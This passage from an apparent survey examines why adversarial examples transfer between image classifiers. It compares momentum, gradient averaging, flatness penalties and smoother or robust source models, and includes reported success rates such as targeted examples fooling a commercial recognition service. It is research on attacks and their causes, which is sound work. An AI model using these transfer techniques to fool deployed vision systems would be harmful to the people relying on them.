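| 7.0 | 76.8% | 14.3% |

Adam and colleagues explained the asymmetry by noting that a perturbation of a given size changes a sensitive network's output more. That would make sensitive networks easier targets, but in the table, transfer to them fell slightly as their sensitivity increased. In the last column, the target's gradient norm is the same in every row and only the source changes, so the drop from 82.3% to 14.3% must come mainly from the source, as with VGG-13. The attack could change each pixel by up to 1, the whole range from black to white, so these rates may not apply to small perturbations.

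The objection succeeds against any explanation that gives each pair of models a single similarity score, such as the cosine between their gradients. It doesn't refute explanations based on boundaries, because the direction of the perturbation comes from the source model and changes when the source and target are swapped. But those explanations are incomplete without a reason why perturbations computed on some source models cross so few other models' boundaries. Wu and colleagues attributed this to irregularities in the source model's gradient.

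The gradient at the clean image does not reliably predict transfer. Adam and colleagues trained other pairs of networks to have nearly perpendicular gradients, and transfer fell from about 29% to about 12%. When they trained pairs to have nearly opposite gradients, transfer rose to about 46%. If the target's confidence changed linearly, a perturbation that follows the source's gradient should make the target more confident in the correct label. Adam and colleagues suggest that the perturbation may have moved the image past a peak in the target's confidence and down the other side.

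### Directions that must transfer

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) proved in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* that some simple models must share adversarial directions. They call a direction adversarial if moving far enough along it changes the label, with no limit on the distance.

Their first result concerns linear classifiers with two labels, +1 and −1, that all classify the same training set correctly. One of these classifiers has the largest margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest training point. Let w* be the direction perpendicular to its boundary. Moving a point labelled +1 against w*, or a point labelled −1 along w*, will eventually fool every classifier in the group.

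The proof uses a standard fact, that w* is a weighted sum of the training points:

w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0

Take any other classifier in the group, with the score w · x + b. Since Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0, adding b inside the sum changes nothing, so

w · w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w · xᵢ + b)

Every term with a non-zero weight is positive, because the classifier labels every training point correctly. So w · w* is positive, and moving against w* steadily lowers the score. A shift slightly longer than the largest margin fools each classifier on at least the training point nearest its boundary. Other points may need a much longer shift.

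Charles and colleagues extended this to two linear classifiers trained on separate samples of n points from the same distribution. With high probability, a shared direction works on at least

(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

points in each sample. Here ρ limits the share of points that a classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, B limits the length of its weight vector, and R limits the length of an input. With n = 10,000, ρ = 0.05 and BR = 10, the formula guarantees about 5,800 points. With BR = 50 it gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

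For neural networks, their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks with two labels and no negative weights in the output layer. In such a network the region labelled −1 is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The adversarial direction runs from a training point labelled −1 to one labelled +1. If a straight path in this direction stayed inside the convex region forever from one starting point, it would do so from every starting point in the region. But the path from the chosen −1 point reaches the +1 point, which is outside the region. The path therefore leaves the region wherever it starts, so the direction is adversarial for every such network at every correctly classified −1 point.

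These results guarantee that a shared direction exists, but not that an attack will find it or that the perturbation will be small. They also can't be used to test whether pockets of wrong predictions matter, because the convexity condition assumed for these ReLU networks rules out such pockets inside the −1 region. Ordinary deep networks don't have to satisfy that condition.

In the theorems, the direction for the ReLU networks also fools linear classifiers trained on the same data, but the maximum-margin direction does not necessarily fool the ReLU networks. Charles and colleagues took this as a sign that adversarial examples transfer better from complex models to simple ones. In their MNIST experiment, examples made for neural networks fooled support vector machines much more often than random noise did, while examples made for support vector machines fooled neural networks only slightly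 more often than noise did.

Wu and colleagues found the opposite on the same dataset. Their one-step examples from a linear model fooled a network with eight hidden layers 64.4% of the time, while examples from that network fooled the linear model 31.2% of the time. The two studies used different attacks and networks, so their results don't strictly conflict, but model complexity alone evidently doesn't determine in which direction examples transfer better.

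### Wider regions in larger networks

Most of the evidence for broad shared regions comes from MNIST. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundaries of much larger networks, a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-70, on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 test images, they found the shortest perturbation that reached the boundary, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on up to 50 directions. They kept the pixel values within range during the search, whereas Tramèr and colleagues clipped them afterwards.

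The boundary stayed close in many directions. Perturbations of length 0.25 along the nearest direction reduced the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 95.3% to 1.9%, and along the tenth direction to 10.5%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 79.9% and 90.8% accuracy under the same perturbations. When Paiton and colleagues tried random directions within the 50-dimensional space, the distance to the boundary increased slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions. They concluded that adversarial examples are not isolated, contrary to what Szegedy and colleagues had suggested.

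This is good evidence that networks have broad adversarial regions near ordinary images, but it has gaps. Paiton and colleagues left out directions in which the boundary lay outside the permitted pixel range, up to 60% of the directions they sampled for the ordinary network. They located each boundary with a binary search, which repeatedly halves an interval containing a change of label. This method finds one crossing but can miss others, so it doesn't show how far the wrong predictions continue beyond the boundary. On MNIST, they found that most adversarial examples lay in thin regions between the decision boundary and the pixel limits.

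The measurements were also made on each network separately and did not cover transfer. Two networks may have decision boundaries at similar distances from an input but in completely different directions. A broad region can still be adversarial for only one network, so the measurements weaken the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets but do not show that networks share adversarial regions.

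*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) compares directions between models that predict responses in brain regions rather than labels. For each model, it finds the set of pixel directions to which the predicted response is most sensitive. It measures the overlap between two sets by the average cosine of their principal angles, which is 1 if the sets span the same space and 0 if every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. Models trained in the standard way were sensitive to different directions, and perturbations transferred poorly between them. Perturbations computed on models trained for robustness transferred better, though they still worked less well on other models than on the ones they were computed on.

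*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial examples can transfer well between adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures, but poorly between an ordinary and an adversarially trained classifier with the same architecture. The overlap between two networks' adversarial regions may therefore depend more on training than on architecture.

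Wang and colleagues also warn that large untargeted perturbations can exaggerate the overlap. At a limit of 16/255, an attack may damage an image enough to cause errors in many models that share no weakness, so the team tests mainly at 4/255. The same concern applies to the MNIST perturbations of length 5. Some errors that two networks share at that size may come from a badly damaged digit, and the regions the networks share at smaller sizes may be narrower.

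## Do attacks that seek flatter maxima transfer better?

Attacks that seek flatter maxima do transfer better, often by tens of percentage points. Comparing different attacks on the same source model tests the local-maximum explanation, but the results are hard to interpret because most attacks that seek flat maxima also combine gradients from many nearby images. Where published figures separate the two effects, combining gradients accounts for most of the improvement.

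### Momentum

Dong and colleagues changed the iterated attack so that each step follows a running sum of gradients:

gₖ₊₁ = μgₖ + ∇L(xₖ)/‖∇L(xₖ)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁)

Dividing by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute entries, puts every step's gradient on the same scale. The decay factor μ sets how quickly the influence of old gradients fades. At μ = 0, the method is the ordinary iterated attack. At μ = 1, about the best value tested, g is the sum of all the normalized gradients so far.

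If private maxima stop examples from transferring, momentum should help by carrying the attack past them. It does so in the earlier one-dimensional example, where the source's loss has a narrow spike at u = 1 and a broad hill at u = 6. The normalised gradient in one dimension is always +1 or −1, so with steps of 0.1, the accumulated gradient g reaches 11 at the top of the spike and is still 5 when the attack reaches u = 1.7 on the far side. The loss starts rising again there, and the attack continues to the hill.

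Dong and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using Inception-v3 as the source model and changing each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale. The table shows the share of examples that fooled each target model.

| Attack | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Ten steps | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

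Momentum more than doubled the success rate of the ten-step attack. Both versions compute ten gradients, so extra computation can't explain the gain. Momentum also makes the steps steadier, which produces a larger perturbation, and that might explain it. Each step was a tenth of the perturbation limit, so a pixel that moved up or down at random would typically end only about 0.32 of the way to the limit.

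### Does climbing further hurt?

If an attack overfits the source model as it climbs the loss surface, more steps should make its examples transfer less well. Dong and colleagues saw transfer fall between one step and ten, but they also shrank the steps as they added more, so that the step sizes always added up to exactly the perturbation limit. A pixel therefore reached the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction.

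Qin and colleagues kept the step size at 2/255, limited each pixel's total change to 16/255, and ran ordinary attacks for up to 400 steps. With that many steps, a pixel can change direction a few times and still reach the limit.

| Source and target | Plain: 10, 100, 400 steps | Momentum: 10, 100, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 67.4%, 79.9%, 79.2% | 87.3%, 85.4%, 85.8% |
| ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | 25.9%, 35.5%, 34.6% | 53.2%, 50.7%, 50.3% |
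| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | 37.2%, 52.0%, 53.7% | 60.2%, 64.3%, 62.5% |
| Inception-v3 to VGG-16 | 39.9%, 53.1%, 55.1% | 60.7%, 62.2%, 63.1% |

Across all twelve pairs of networks tested, the plain attack gained 8 to 17 points between 10 and 100 steps. It then leveled off without getting appreciably worse, changing by no more than about 3 points in either direction between 100 and 400 steps.

Results from Wu and colleagues suggest the same. When the attack took 100 steps of size 1 instead of five steps of size 5, transfer from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 rose from 58.7% to 62.2%, and transfer in the other direction rose from 15.9% to 24.1%. A single step from VGG-13 had reached 19.1%, so its apparent advantage disappeared once the iterated attack ran for longer. The figures come from separate experiments, which may have used different photographs.

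In the table above, momentum leads the plain attack by 20 to 27 points after ten steps but by only 7 to 16 points after 400, so much of its early lead comes from faster progress. If the plain attack had been stuck in a poor maximum after ten steps, another 90 steps shouldn't have helped it so much. Momentum's remaining lead could still come from escaping maxima.

Targeted attacks can transfer much better when they run for longer. Qin and colleagues report that Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, made targeted examples transfer fairly well by using many more steps and a different loss. This logit loss rewards a higher raw score for the chosen label. Its gradient doesn't vanish as the source model becomes sure of that label, whereas the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero.

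Qin and colleagues' figures show that the result depends heavily on the rest of the attack. With the logit loss, plain targeted examples made on ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 0.9% of the time after 10 steps, 5.3% after 100 and 4.5% after 400. When the attack also randomly resized and padded the image before computing gradients, the rates rose to 8.4%, 54.8% and 62.6%.

This evidence contradicts the strong version of the overfitting claim, in which further climbing on the source model's loss steadily reduces transfer. It is consistent with a weaker version, in which the plain attack settles on something specific to the source and transfer stops improving. Random resizing may prevent this by repeatedly changing the loss surface, so that the attack can rely only on features common to many versions of it. A maximum specific to the source would produce this plateau, but so would any source-specific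 direction that keeps raising the source's loss without affecting the target.

### Averaging away the noise

Wu and colleagues built an attack on the noise-averaged gradient described earlier, using m noisy copies at each step:

G = (1/m) Σ ∇L(xₖ + ξᵢ), where each ξᵢ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

xₖ₊₁ = clip( xₖ + α · sign(G) )

Averaging the source model's gradient brought it closer to the target's. In a slice of input space around one photograph, moving along the component that averaging removed fooled only the source. If that component is what stops adversarial examples from transferring, attacks that use the averaged gradient should transfer better.

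The transfer test by Wu and colleagues is unusually well controlled because both attacks used 100 gradients per image. The ordinary attack took 100 steps, and the averaged attack took five, averaging gradients over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step.

| Source and target | Ordinary | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152 | 50.1% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121 | 52.5% | 81.3% |
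| ResNet-34 to VGG-13 | 53.8% | 74.8% |
| VGG-13 to ResNet-152 | 14.3% | 33.5% |
| VGG-13 to VGG-19 | 90.6% | 96.4% |

For most of these pairs, the transfer success rate was 19 to 30 percentage points higher when the attack used the same amount of computation to sample nearby points instead of taking more ascent steps.

That is good evidence that the source's gradient contains a lot of detail specific to that model, but much weaker evidence that attacks fail because they get stuck at local maxima. Averaging the gradient also helps an attack that can't get stuck. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues also tested averaging on a *single-step* attack, which jumps straight to the edge of the ball instead of climbing. Its success rose from 71.6% to 90.0% when transferring from ResNet-20 to a DenseNet, and from 72.0% to 90.5% in the other direction. The five-step attack gained less,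 12 and 6 percentage points, though it had less room to improve.

I would therefore separate two ideas that papers on transfer tend to run together.

Adversarial examples may fail to transfer because the source model's gradient is rough and points partly in a direction specific to that model, or because the attack ends at a local maximum that other models don't share. Averaging gradients should help in either case, but only the rough gradient can explain why it improves the transfer of single-step attacks.

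Averaging had almost no effect when the source was LeNet, a small, older network that classified only 76.9% of the test images correctly. It changed the single-step attack's success rate on the other two networks by at most 0.3 percentage points. Removing detail specific to the source helps only if the target shares what remains, as the explanation's first premise requires.

### Searching for the worst neighbour

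Qin and colleagues went after sharp maxima directly. Instead of asking for a high loss at one image, they asked for a high loss at the worst image nearby:

maximise, over allowed x′, the value of min L(x′ + n) over all n with ‖n‖ ≤ r

The attack solves a min-max problem, and each step has two parts. First, an inner search takes several small steps downhill on the source model's loss to find a shift n that weakens the attack, called a reverse adversarial perturbation. The attack then computes the gradient at x′ + n and uses it to move x′ uphill. A narrow peak should score badly on this objective because the inner search quickly finds nearby points with low loss.

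On average, the method raised the success rate of the plain untargeted attack by 9.6 points and that of the momentum attack by 16.3 points. With ResNet-50 as the source, the plain attack's success rate rose from 79.2% to 91.5% on DenseNet-121 and from 34.6% to 57.0% on Inception-v3. With VGG-16 as the source, the inner search did not help the plain attack, whose success rate on ResNet-50 was 53.7% without it and 53.0% with it. The momentum attack from VGG-16 still improved, from 62.5% to 76.2%.

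In a later variant, the inner search begins only after 100 ordinary steps. When this variant was added to an attack that combined momentum with random resizing and shifting, the success rate of examples transferred from ResNet-50 to a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, rose from 27.9% to 42.7%. The targeted success rate on the same transformer rose only from 0.4% to 1.7%. When added to a stronger combination of attacks, the variant increased the number of targeted examples that worked on Google's commercial image-recognition service from 232 to 342 out of 500.

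The inner search adds six gradients to each step, so a 400-step attack needs 2,800 gradients instead of 400. Running the plain attack for more steps wouldn't have made it transfer as well, since it levels off after about 100, but averaging the extra gradients might have helped just as much.

One of Qin and colleagues' comparisons comes close to testing this. Starting from the same combined attack, they either averaged the gradient over ten randomly resized copies at each step or used the inner search, which costs about nine gradients per step. These are the targeted success rates from ResNet-50:

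| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined attack | 74.9% | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| With ten resized copies | 76.9% | 66.9% | 11.2% |
| With the inner search | 78.2% | 72.9% | 28.3% |
| With both | 86.1% | 79.5% | 32.8% |

On Inception-v3, the inner search more than doubled the success rate, while averaging barely changed it. This is the best evidence in these experiments that searching for bad neighbours helps beyond the extra computation it uses. However, the averaged copies differed by resizing, which the attack already did at random. Averaging over pixel noise, as Wu and colleagues did, would have been a stronger baseline.

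### Penalising steep surroundings

Ge and colleagues subtracted a penalty for steepness from the loss:

maximise L(x′) − λ · max ‖∇L(x′ + v)‖ over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ r

Finding the steepest point nearby is too slow, so they sample a random neighbour s and penalise the slope there. The gradient of the penalty involves the Hessian, which they approximate by comparing two gradients. If g is the gradient at s, and g* is the gradient a short distance α downhill from s, the direction to follow becomes approximately

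(1 − δ)g + δg*, where δ = λ/α

The attack achieved its best results at δ = 0.5, where the update is exactly the average of two neighbouring gradients. Even the flatness penalty therefore amounts to gradient averaging. The full attack repeats this calculation for 20 random neighbours at each of ten steps and adds momentum.

The table compares it with other attacks from Inception-v3, all with a limit of 16/255. The counts of gradients follow from the published settings.

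| Attack | Gradients per image | Inception-v4 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 10 | 51.0% | 18.9% | 22.2% |
| Momentum, sampling along the last gradient | 110 | 80.7% | 26.0% | 36.7% |
| Momentum, corrected by 20 neighbours | about 200 | 74.8% | 28.4% | 40.8% |
| Qin and colleagues | about 3,000 | 84.5% | 35.2% | 50.2% |
| Ge and colleagues | 400 | 90.6% | 44.7% | 64.5% |

The number of gradients clearly doesn't determine the ranking. But the two attacks in the middle of the table do much better than momentum alone, even though they have no explicit flatness objective.

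Ge and colleagues say that such results strongly validate their assumption that flatter examples transfer better. But like Qin and colleagues, they plotted flatness only on the source model, so neither team's plots can show whether the same region was also flat for a target model. Qin and colleagues moved each example along 20 random directions and averaged the change in ResNet-50's loss. Ge and colleagues plotted Inception-v3's loss along two random directions for a handful of images. For three of the five images in their appendix, their example transferred and every rival attack's example failed.

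### How much does the penalty add?

Ge and colleagues' appendix contains enough to separate the penalty from the sampling. In one experiment they used the penalty without any random neighbours. In another they kept the 20 neighbours but shrank α to 0.00001 while holding δ at 0.5. Because λ = δα, this makes the penalty about 600 times weaker. They describe the attack as degrading to ordinary momentum in this case, but it still samples 20 neighbours, and its success rate remains far higher. Putting the experiments together gives these rates on Inception-v4:

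| | Almost no penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No random neighbours | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| 20 random neighbours | 85.3% | 91.6% |

The penalty adds about 6 points and sampling about 35, whether or not the other is used. On Inception-ResNet-v2, the penalty adds about 6 or 7 points and sampling 37 to 39. Explicitly seeking flatness therefore helps, but most of the improvement comes from averaging gradients over noisy images, much as in Wu and colleagues' attack five years earlier.

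The approximation doesn't explain the small effect. When Ge and colleagues computed the Hessian term exactly, the plain attack succeeded 39.2% of the time on Inception-v4, compared with 37.9% with the approximation and 27.8% without the penalty. The gain of about 10 points over the attack without the penalty probably includes some benefit from sampling one random neighbour.

Averaging may itself lead to flatter maxima, so flatness could still explain why it works. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* found that random sampling flattened the plotted surface even without the other parts of these attacks. But the single-step results show that averaging also improves the attack's direction before maxima become relevant, and no experiment here holds that direction fixed while changing only the flatness.

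### Neighbourhoods that contain the original image

The size of the neighbourhoods is another reason to doubt that these attacks find broad, high plateaus. For most of their attacks, Qin and colleagues set r to 16/255, the same as the perturbation limit. The original image is then within r of every allowed adversarial example, so the inner search could undo the entire perturbation. The lowest loss in the neighbourhood therefore can't be higher than the loss on the original image, which the source model normally classifies correctly.

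The attack's optimization problem would have no useful solution if it were solved exactly. The attack works because its inner search is short and rough. It computes gradients at images where this search has partly undone the attack, which probably favours changes that still raise the loss there. Larger neighbourhoods generally made the targeted attack stronger in the reported tests, even when they were too large for the loss to be uniformly high within them.

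Ge and colleagues' neighbourhood is larger still, at 48/255. Any two allowed images differ by at most 32/255 at each pixel, so every example's neighbourhood contains every allowed image, including the original, and no choice of example could make all of it flat. Random samples will almost never land on the original, though. They are very noisy images, with a noise standard deviation of about 28 on the 0–255 scale, compared with the 15 to 20 that worked best for Wu and colleagues. At this scale the attack looks more like a way of finding a direction that raises the loss across many noisy versions of the image than a search for a flat peak.

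### The attacks of 2025

By 2025, researchers were arguing that earlier attacks had sought the wrong kind of flatness. Zhang and colleagues combined a penalty on the fall in loss with a penalty on the slope, to avoid the deceptive flatness described earlier. For each random neighbour, they compute four gradients, g₀ to g₃, at points a short distance apart. Their first version followed

g₀ + λ[β(g₁ − g₀) + (1 − β)(g₃ − g₂)]

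where the differences between gradients represent the two penalties. In their plots, the average of this combined gradient turned negative after about seven steps. They fixed the problem by adding g₁ + g₂ + g₃, and the attack became much stronger.

With the published settings, the flatness terms have almost no effect on the final version of the attack. The step size is 1.6/255 (about 0.0063) and β is 0.5, so λ, their product, is about 0.003. Each of the four gradients therefore has a weight between 0.998 and 1.002. The attack follows the unweighted sum of 80 gradients taken near the current image, to within a fraction of a percent.

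It still transfers better than Ge and colleagues' attack, including to the transformers ViT-B/16 and PiT-S:

| Source | ViT-B/16: Ge, Zhang | PiT-S: Ge, Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 50.7%, 56.7% | 51.2%, 59.2% |
| Inception-v4 | 54.7%, 62.8% | 54.9%, 68.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 47.7%, 48.7% | 45.1%, 49.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 50.8%, 55.1% | 48.3%, 52.4% |

The gains range from 1 to 13 points, but the attack computes 800 gradients per image instead of 400. The extra gradients may not explain all of the improvement, since Ge and colleagues found that their own attack improved only slightly beyond 12 neighbours. Zhang and colleagues also changed where the attack samples, shifting each random neighbour by up to 2.4/255 per pixel according to a running sum of earlier gradients. They present this as a way to make the samples more varied, but the signs in their formula mean that it moves the samples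 towards higher loss.

Gradient-guided sampling does the same thing more openly. Random sampling moves each pixel up or down by a random amount. The guided version keeps the random amount but takes the direction from the previous sample's gradient:

sₖ = x′ + |p| · sign(gₖ₋₁)

Here p is random noise and gₖ₋₁ is the gradient at the previous sample. The attack is designed to reach maxima that are both high and flat, because the average gradient over purely random samples can deviate from the best ascent direction. The paper reports that this attack transfers better than earlier ones.

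Qin and colleagues take their gradients at neighbours with a lower loss, to expose sharp peaks. The guided attack takes its gradients at neighbours where the loss should be higher, and it also improves transfer. This suggests that sampling lower-loss neighbours is not essential to improving transfer.

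## Do smoother source models give more transferable examples?

Smoother source models usually give more transferable examples, but too much smoothness hurts transfer because the source's gradients become less like the target's. The experiments below keep the attack the same and change the source model, so a better optimiser can't explain the differences. Several of the most successful methods also flatten the loss over weights, which is not the same as removing sharp maxima over inputs.

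### How much does the target's loss rise?

Demontis and colleagues measured transfer by the target's loss on the adversarial example. For a small perturbation r, that loss rises by about r · gₜ, where gₜ is the target's gradient at the clean image. The attacker doesn't know gₜ and follows the source's gradient gₛ instead. Under an L2 limit of ε, the best step on a straight slope is r = ε gₛ/‖gₛ‖, which gives

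rise in the target's loss ≈ ε (gₛ · gₜ)/‖gₛ‖ = ε‖gₜ‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A direct attack on the target would raise its loss by ε‖gₜ‖, so the cosine is the share of the direct attack's effect that survives transfer.

In the earlier two-pixel example, the target's gradient has a length of 0.67 and a cosine of 0.32 with the source's gradient. With ε = 0.2, the predicted rise is 0.04, compared with 0.13 for a direct attack. The cosine scales the predicted rise in this way only under an L2 limit. Under an L-infinity limit, the attack moves by ε · sign(gₛ), and the predicted rise is ε sign(gₛ) · gₜ. For the two-pixel pair, that is zero even though the cosine is still 0.32.

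The source's smoothness doesn't appear in either formula, because the size of its gradient cancels out and a linear approximation has no curvature. To this approximation, a smoother source can help only if its gradient points in a better direction.

Demontis and colleagues took two measures from the formula: the size of the target's gradient, ‖gₜ‖, and the gradient alignment, cos θ. They added a measure of how much the source's loss at a given input varies when one retrains the source on other samples of the same kind of data:

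V = E[L²] − (E[L])²

where E is the average over training sets. If V is large, they argued, the maxima of the loss probably move from one training run to the next, and an example that sits on one of them will fail elsewhere.

In the single-feature diagram mentioned earlier, the adversarial point computed on a complex model does not fool even a classifier of the same type trained on other data. The point computed on a simple model fools both the simple and the complex target.

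V is only loosely connected to the local-maxima explanation. Demontis and colleagues computed it at unaltered inputs and averaged it over the test set, so it doesn't locate any maximum. V also depends on the scale of the classifier's scores. Their attack maximises the raw score for the wrong label, so halving all the scores would cut V to a quarter without changing any adversarial example.

### Simple and complex sources

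They tested the idea on handwritten 8s and 9s, training the source and the target on separate sets of 5,900 images and repeating the experiment ten times. The sources were linear support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers, support vector machines with a curved boundary, and small neural networks. They trained a simple version of each with strong regularisation (a training penalty that discourages complicated solutions) and a complex version with little or none.

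For all five types, the simple version was the better source (p < 0.01), and examples from sources with lower V transferred better. Simple sources worked about as well when trained on a fifth of the data. The result also held on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to a piece of malware to make it look harmless (p ≤ 0.02 for each type).

Gradient alignment also correlated significantly with the similarity between perturbations computed on the source and on the target, which is nearly guaranteed because the attack builds perturbations from gradients. More usefully, it correlated with the ratio of the target's error under a transferred attack to its error under a direct one.

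These results are good evidence that simpler source models give more transferable examples, but they don't show much about whether local maxima are the reason. Three of the five model types are linear, so the score the attack maximises is linear in the input and has no poor local maxima where the attack could get stuck. The simpler versions of these models still transferred better, so regularisation must have improved the direction of the gradient, as expected from the first-order formula.

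The researchers also noticed that complex models could be fooled with smaller perturbations, and attributed this to local maxima closer to the starting image. A larger gradient would have the same effect, because a perturbation reaches the decision boundary sooner along a steeper slope.

The face-recognition data concern poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training set, so they provide little evidence about adversarial examples. In that experiment, simple and complex source models did not differ significantly. With poisoned digits, higher V even helped transfer when the source was a support vector machine.

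### Undertrained and averaged networks

Stopping training early is another way to get a simpler source model. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* reports that examples from a single undertrained network transfer well to varied architectures and beat the best attack methods of the time. It concludes that undertraining reduces the local maxima that hinder transfer. The regression described earlier supports a role for curvature, but it doesn't show that attacks on the fully trained network stopped at local maxima.

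In *LGV* (2022), Gubri, Cordy and colleagues instead trained for longer, taking a finished ResNet-50 through another 5 to 10 passes of the ImageNet training data at a high, constant learning rate. The weights moved over a wide region instead of settling, and the researchers saved a copy of the network four times per pass. Each attack step used the gradient of one randomly chosen copy, so the attack needed no more gradients than an attack on a single network.

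The table gives success rates on 2,000 photographs that every target classified correctly.

| Source | On another ResNet-50 | On DenseNet-201 | On Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 45.3% | 17.5% | 5.3% |
| Original with random noise in its weights | 60.6% | 22.9% | 6.6% |
| One network with the copies' average weights | 84.9% | 44.2% | 12.2% |
| Average network with random noise in its weights | 90.2% | 49.9% | 13.5% |
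| The saved copies in turn | 95.4% | 69.3% | 25.3% |

Across eight targets, using the saved copies beat four earlier techniques and their combinations by 1.8 to 59.9 percentage points. (The paper's introduction puts the lower figure at 3.1, but its detailed results support 1.8.)

Flatness over weights partly explains why some source models give more transferable examples. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian over weights was 558 for the original network, 168 for a typical copy and 30 for the average network. Moving the weights a distance of 100 in random directions raised the loss on clean images to 6.67 for the original network but only to 0.40 for the average network. The average network is a single model, so its large advantage over the original in transfer can't come from attacking many models at once.

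But flatness over weights can't explain the last row. The copies were sharper than their average, yet using them in turn worked better than attacking the average network. A single copy was flatter than the original network but transferred less well than the whole collection. Gubri and colleagues concluded that the directions in which the copies differ also matter. When they added those differences from one training run to the average network from another, the resulting examples transferred 8.6 points better on average than when they added random noise. An attack that has to work on a varied set of networks presumably relies less on any one network's peculiarities.

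To examine flatness over inputs, they plotted the loss, averaged over 500 images, on the plane through the clean image, the adversarial example made with the copies and the one made with the original network. The original network's loss had a sharp peak, whereas the copies' combined loss had a wide high region. The loss contours of a ResNet-50 target resembled those of the copies, shifted slightly.

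That is the closest any work discussed here comes to showing that a target's loss surface is a shifted copy of the source's, which is the condition under which flatness itself would help an example transfer. The evidence is still weak, because averaging over 500 images removes each image's irregularities, and the match may not hold for individual images. The combined loss also averages over many networks, so it would look smoother than one network's loss anyway.

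### Early stopping and sharpness-aware training

A fully trained network is often a worse source than the same network partway through training. One explanation was that networks learn robust features, patterns that survive small perturbations, before fragile ones. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) tested this in *Going Further* with versions of CIFAR-10 that other researchers had altered to contain mostly robust or mostly fragile features.

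If the explanation were right, a source trained on fragile features should have transferred better as training went on. Instead, sources trained on robust features and sources trained on fragile features both transferred best at about the same time, then declined. The best time to stop training an ordinary source was also the same whether the target was trained on robust or fragile features. This is fairly strong evidence against the proposed order of learning, but not against the idea that networks rely on both kinds of feature.

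Gubri and colleagues examined the learning rate instead. Their standard schedule divided it by ten after epochs 50 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Transfer to each of ten target models peaked when the source model was between epochs 51 and 55. When they moved the drop to epoch 25, 75, 100 or 125, the peak moved with it, and with a constant learning rate there was no peak. The sharpness of the loss over weights fell abruptly each time the learning rate dropped, then rose slowly as transfer declined.

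The timing fits an explanation based on sharpness, but cutting the learning rate also changes many other things in the network. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) allows a stronger test because it reduces sharpness deliberately. At every training step, it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The trained network should then have low loss across a neighbourhood of weights. The usual ρ is 0.05, but 0.3 worked best for transfer.

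These are average success rates on ten targets, with a ResNet-50 source and a perturbation limit of 4/255:

| How the source was trained | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training to the end | 17.8% | 56.1% |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 20.0% | 70.2% |
| Average of late weights | 20.8% | 60.3% |
| Slight adversarial training | 49.7% | 62.5% |
| SAM with large ρ | 48.8% | 85.5% |

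SAM improved transfer by about 30 points on both datasets, far more than early stopping did on ImageNet. Better accuracy doesn't explain the gain, because a ResNet-18 trained with large ρ classified 67.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 69.8% for ordinary training. Stronger weight decay, a form of regularisation that keeps the weights small, made transfer worse here, although Demontis and colleagues had used weight decay to create their simple neural network.

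These experiments measured sharpness only over weights. One result suggests that SAM doesn't work mainly by removing sharp maxima over inputs. Qin and colleagues' attack, which searches for the worst nearby image, is designed to avoid such maxima. On ImageNet it raised the ordinary source's success rate from 17.8% to 26.2%, and the SAM source's from 48.8% to 56.2%. If SAM had already removed the sharp maxima, the attack should have helped the SAM source much less. Momentum, which has no flatness objective, did slightly better than that attack on both sources.

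### A little robustness

Adversarial training smooths the loss over inputs more directly. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon used ResNet-50 source models adversarially trained against perturbations up to a chosen L2 length. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs using a strong targeted attack with 300 steps, momentum, random image transformations and the logit loss.

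| Target | Ordinary source | Source robust to 0.1 | Source robust to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over a photograph, changes each colour value by only about 0.07 on the 0–255 scale. Yet sources trained with perturbations of about this length gave the best transfer to every convolutional target, and transfer fell as the sources became more robust. The transformers, including CLIP, which learns to match photographs with captions, were easier to fool with examples from somewhat more robust sources. Against targets that were also adversarially trained, transfer kept improving as the source became more robust.

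As with Katzir and Elovici's random forests, the source model's smoothness alone can't explain why its examples transfer better to some targets than to others. Transfer must also depend on something about the pair of models.

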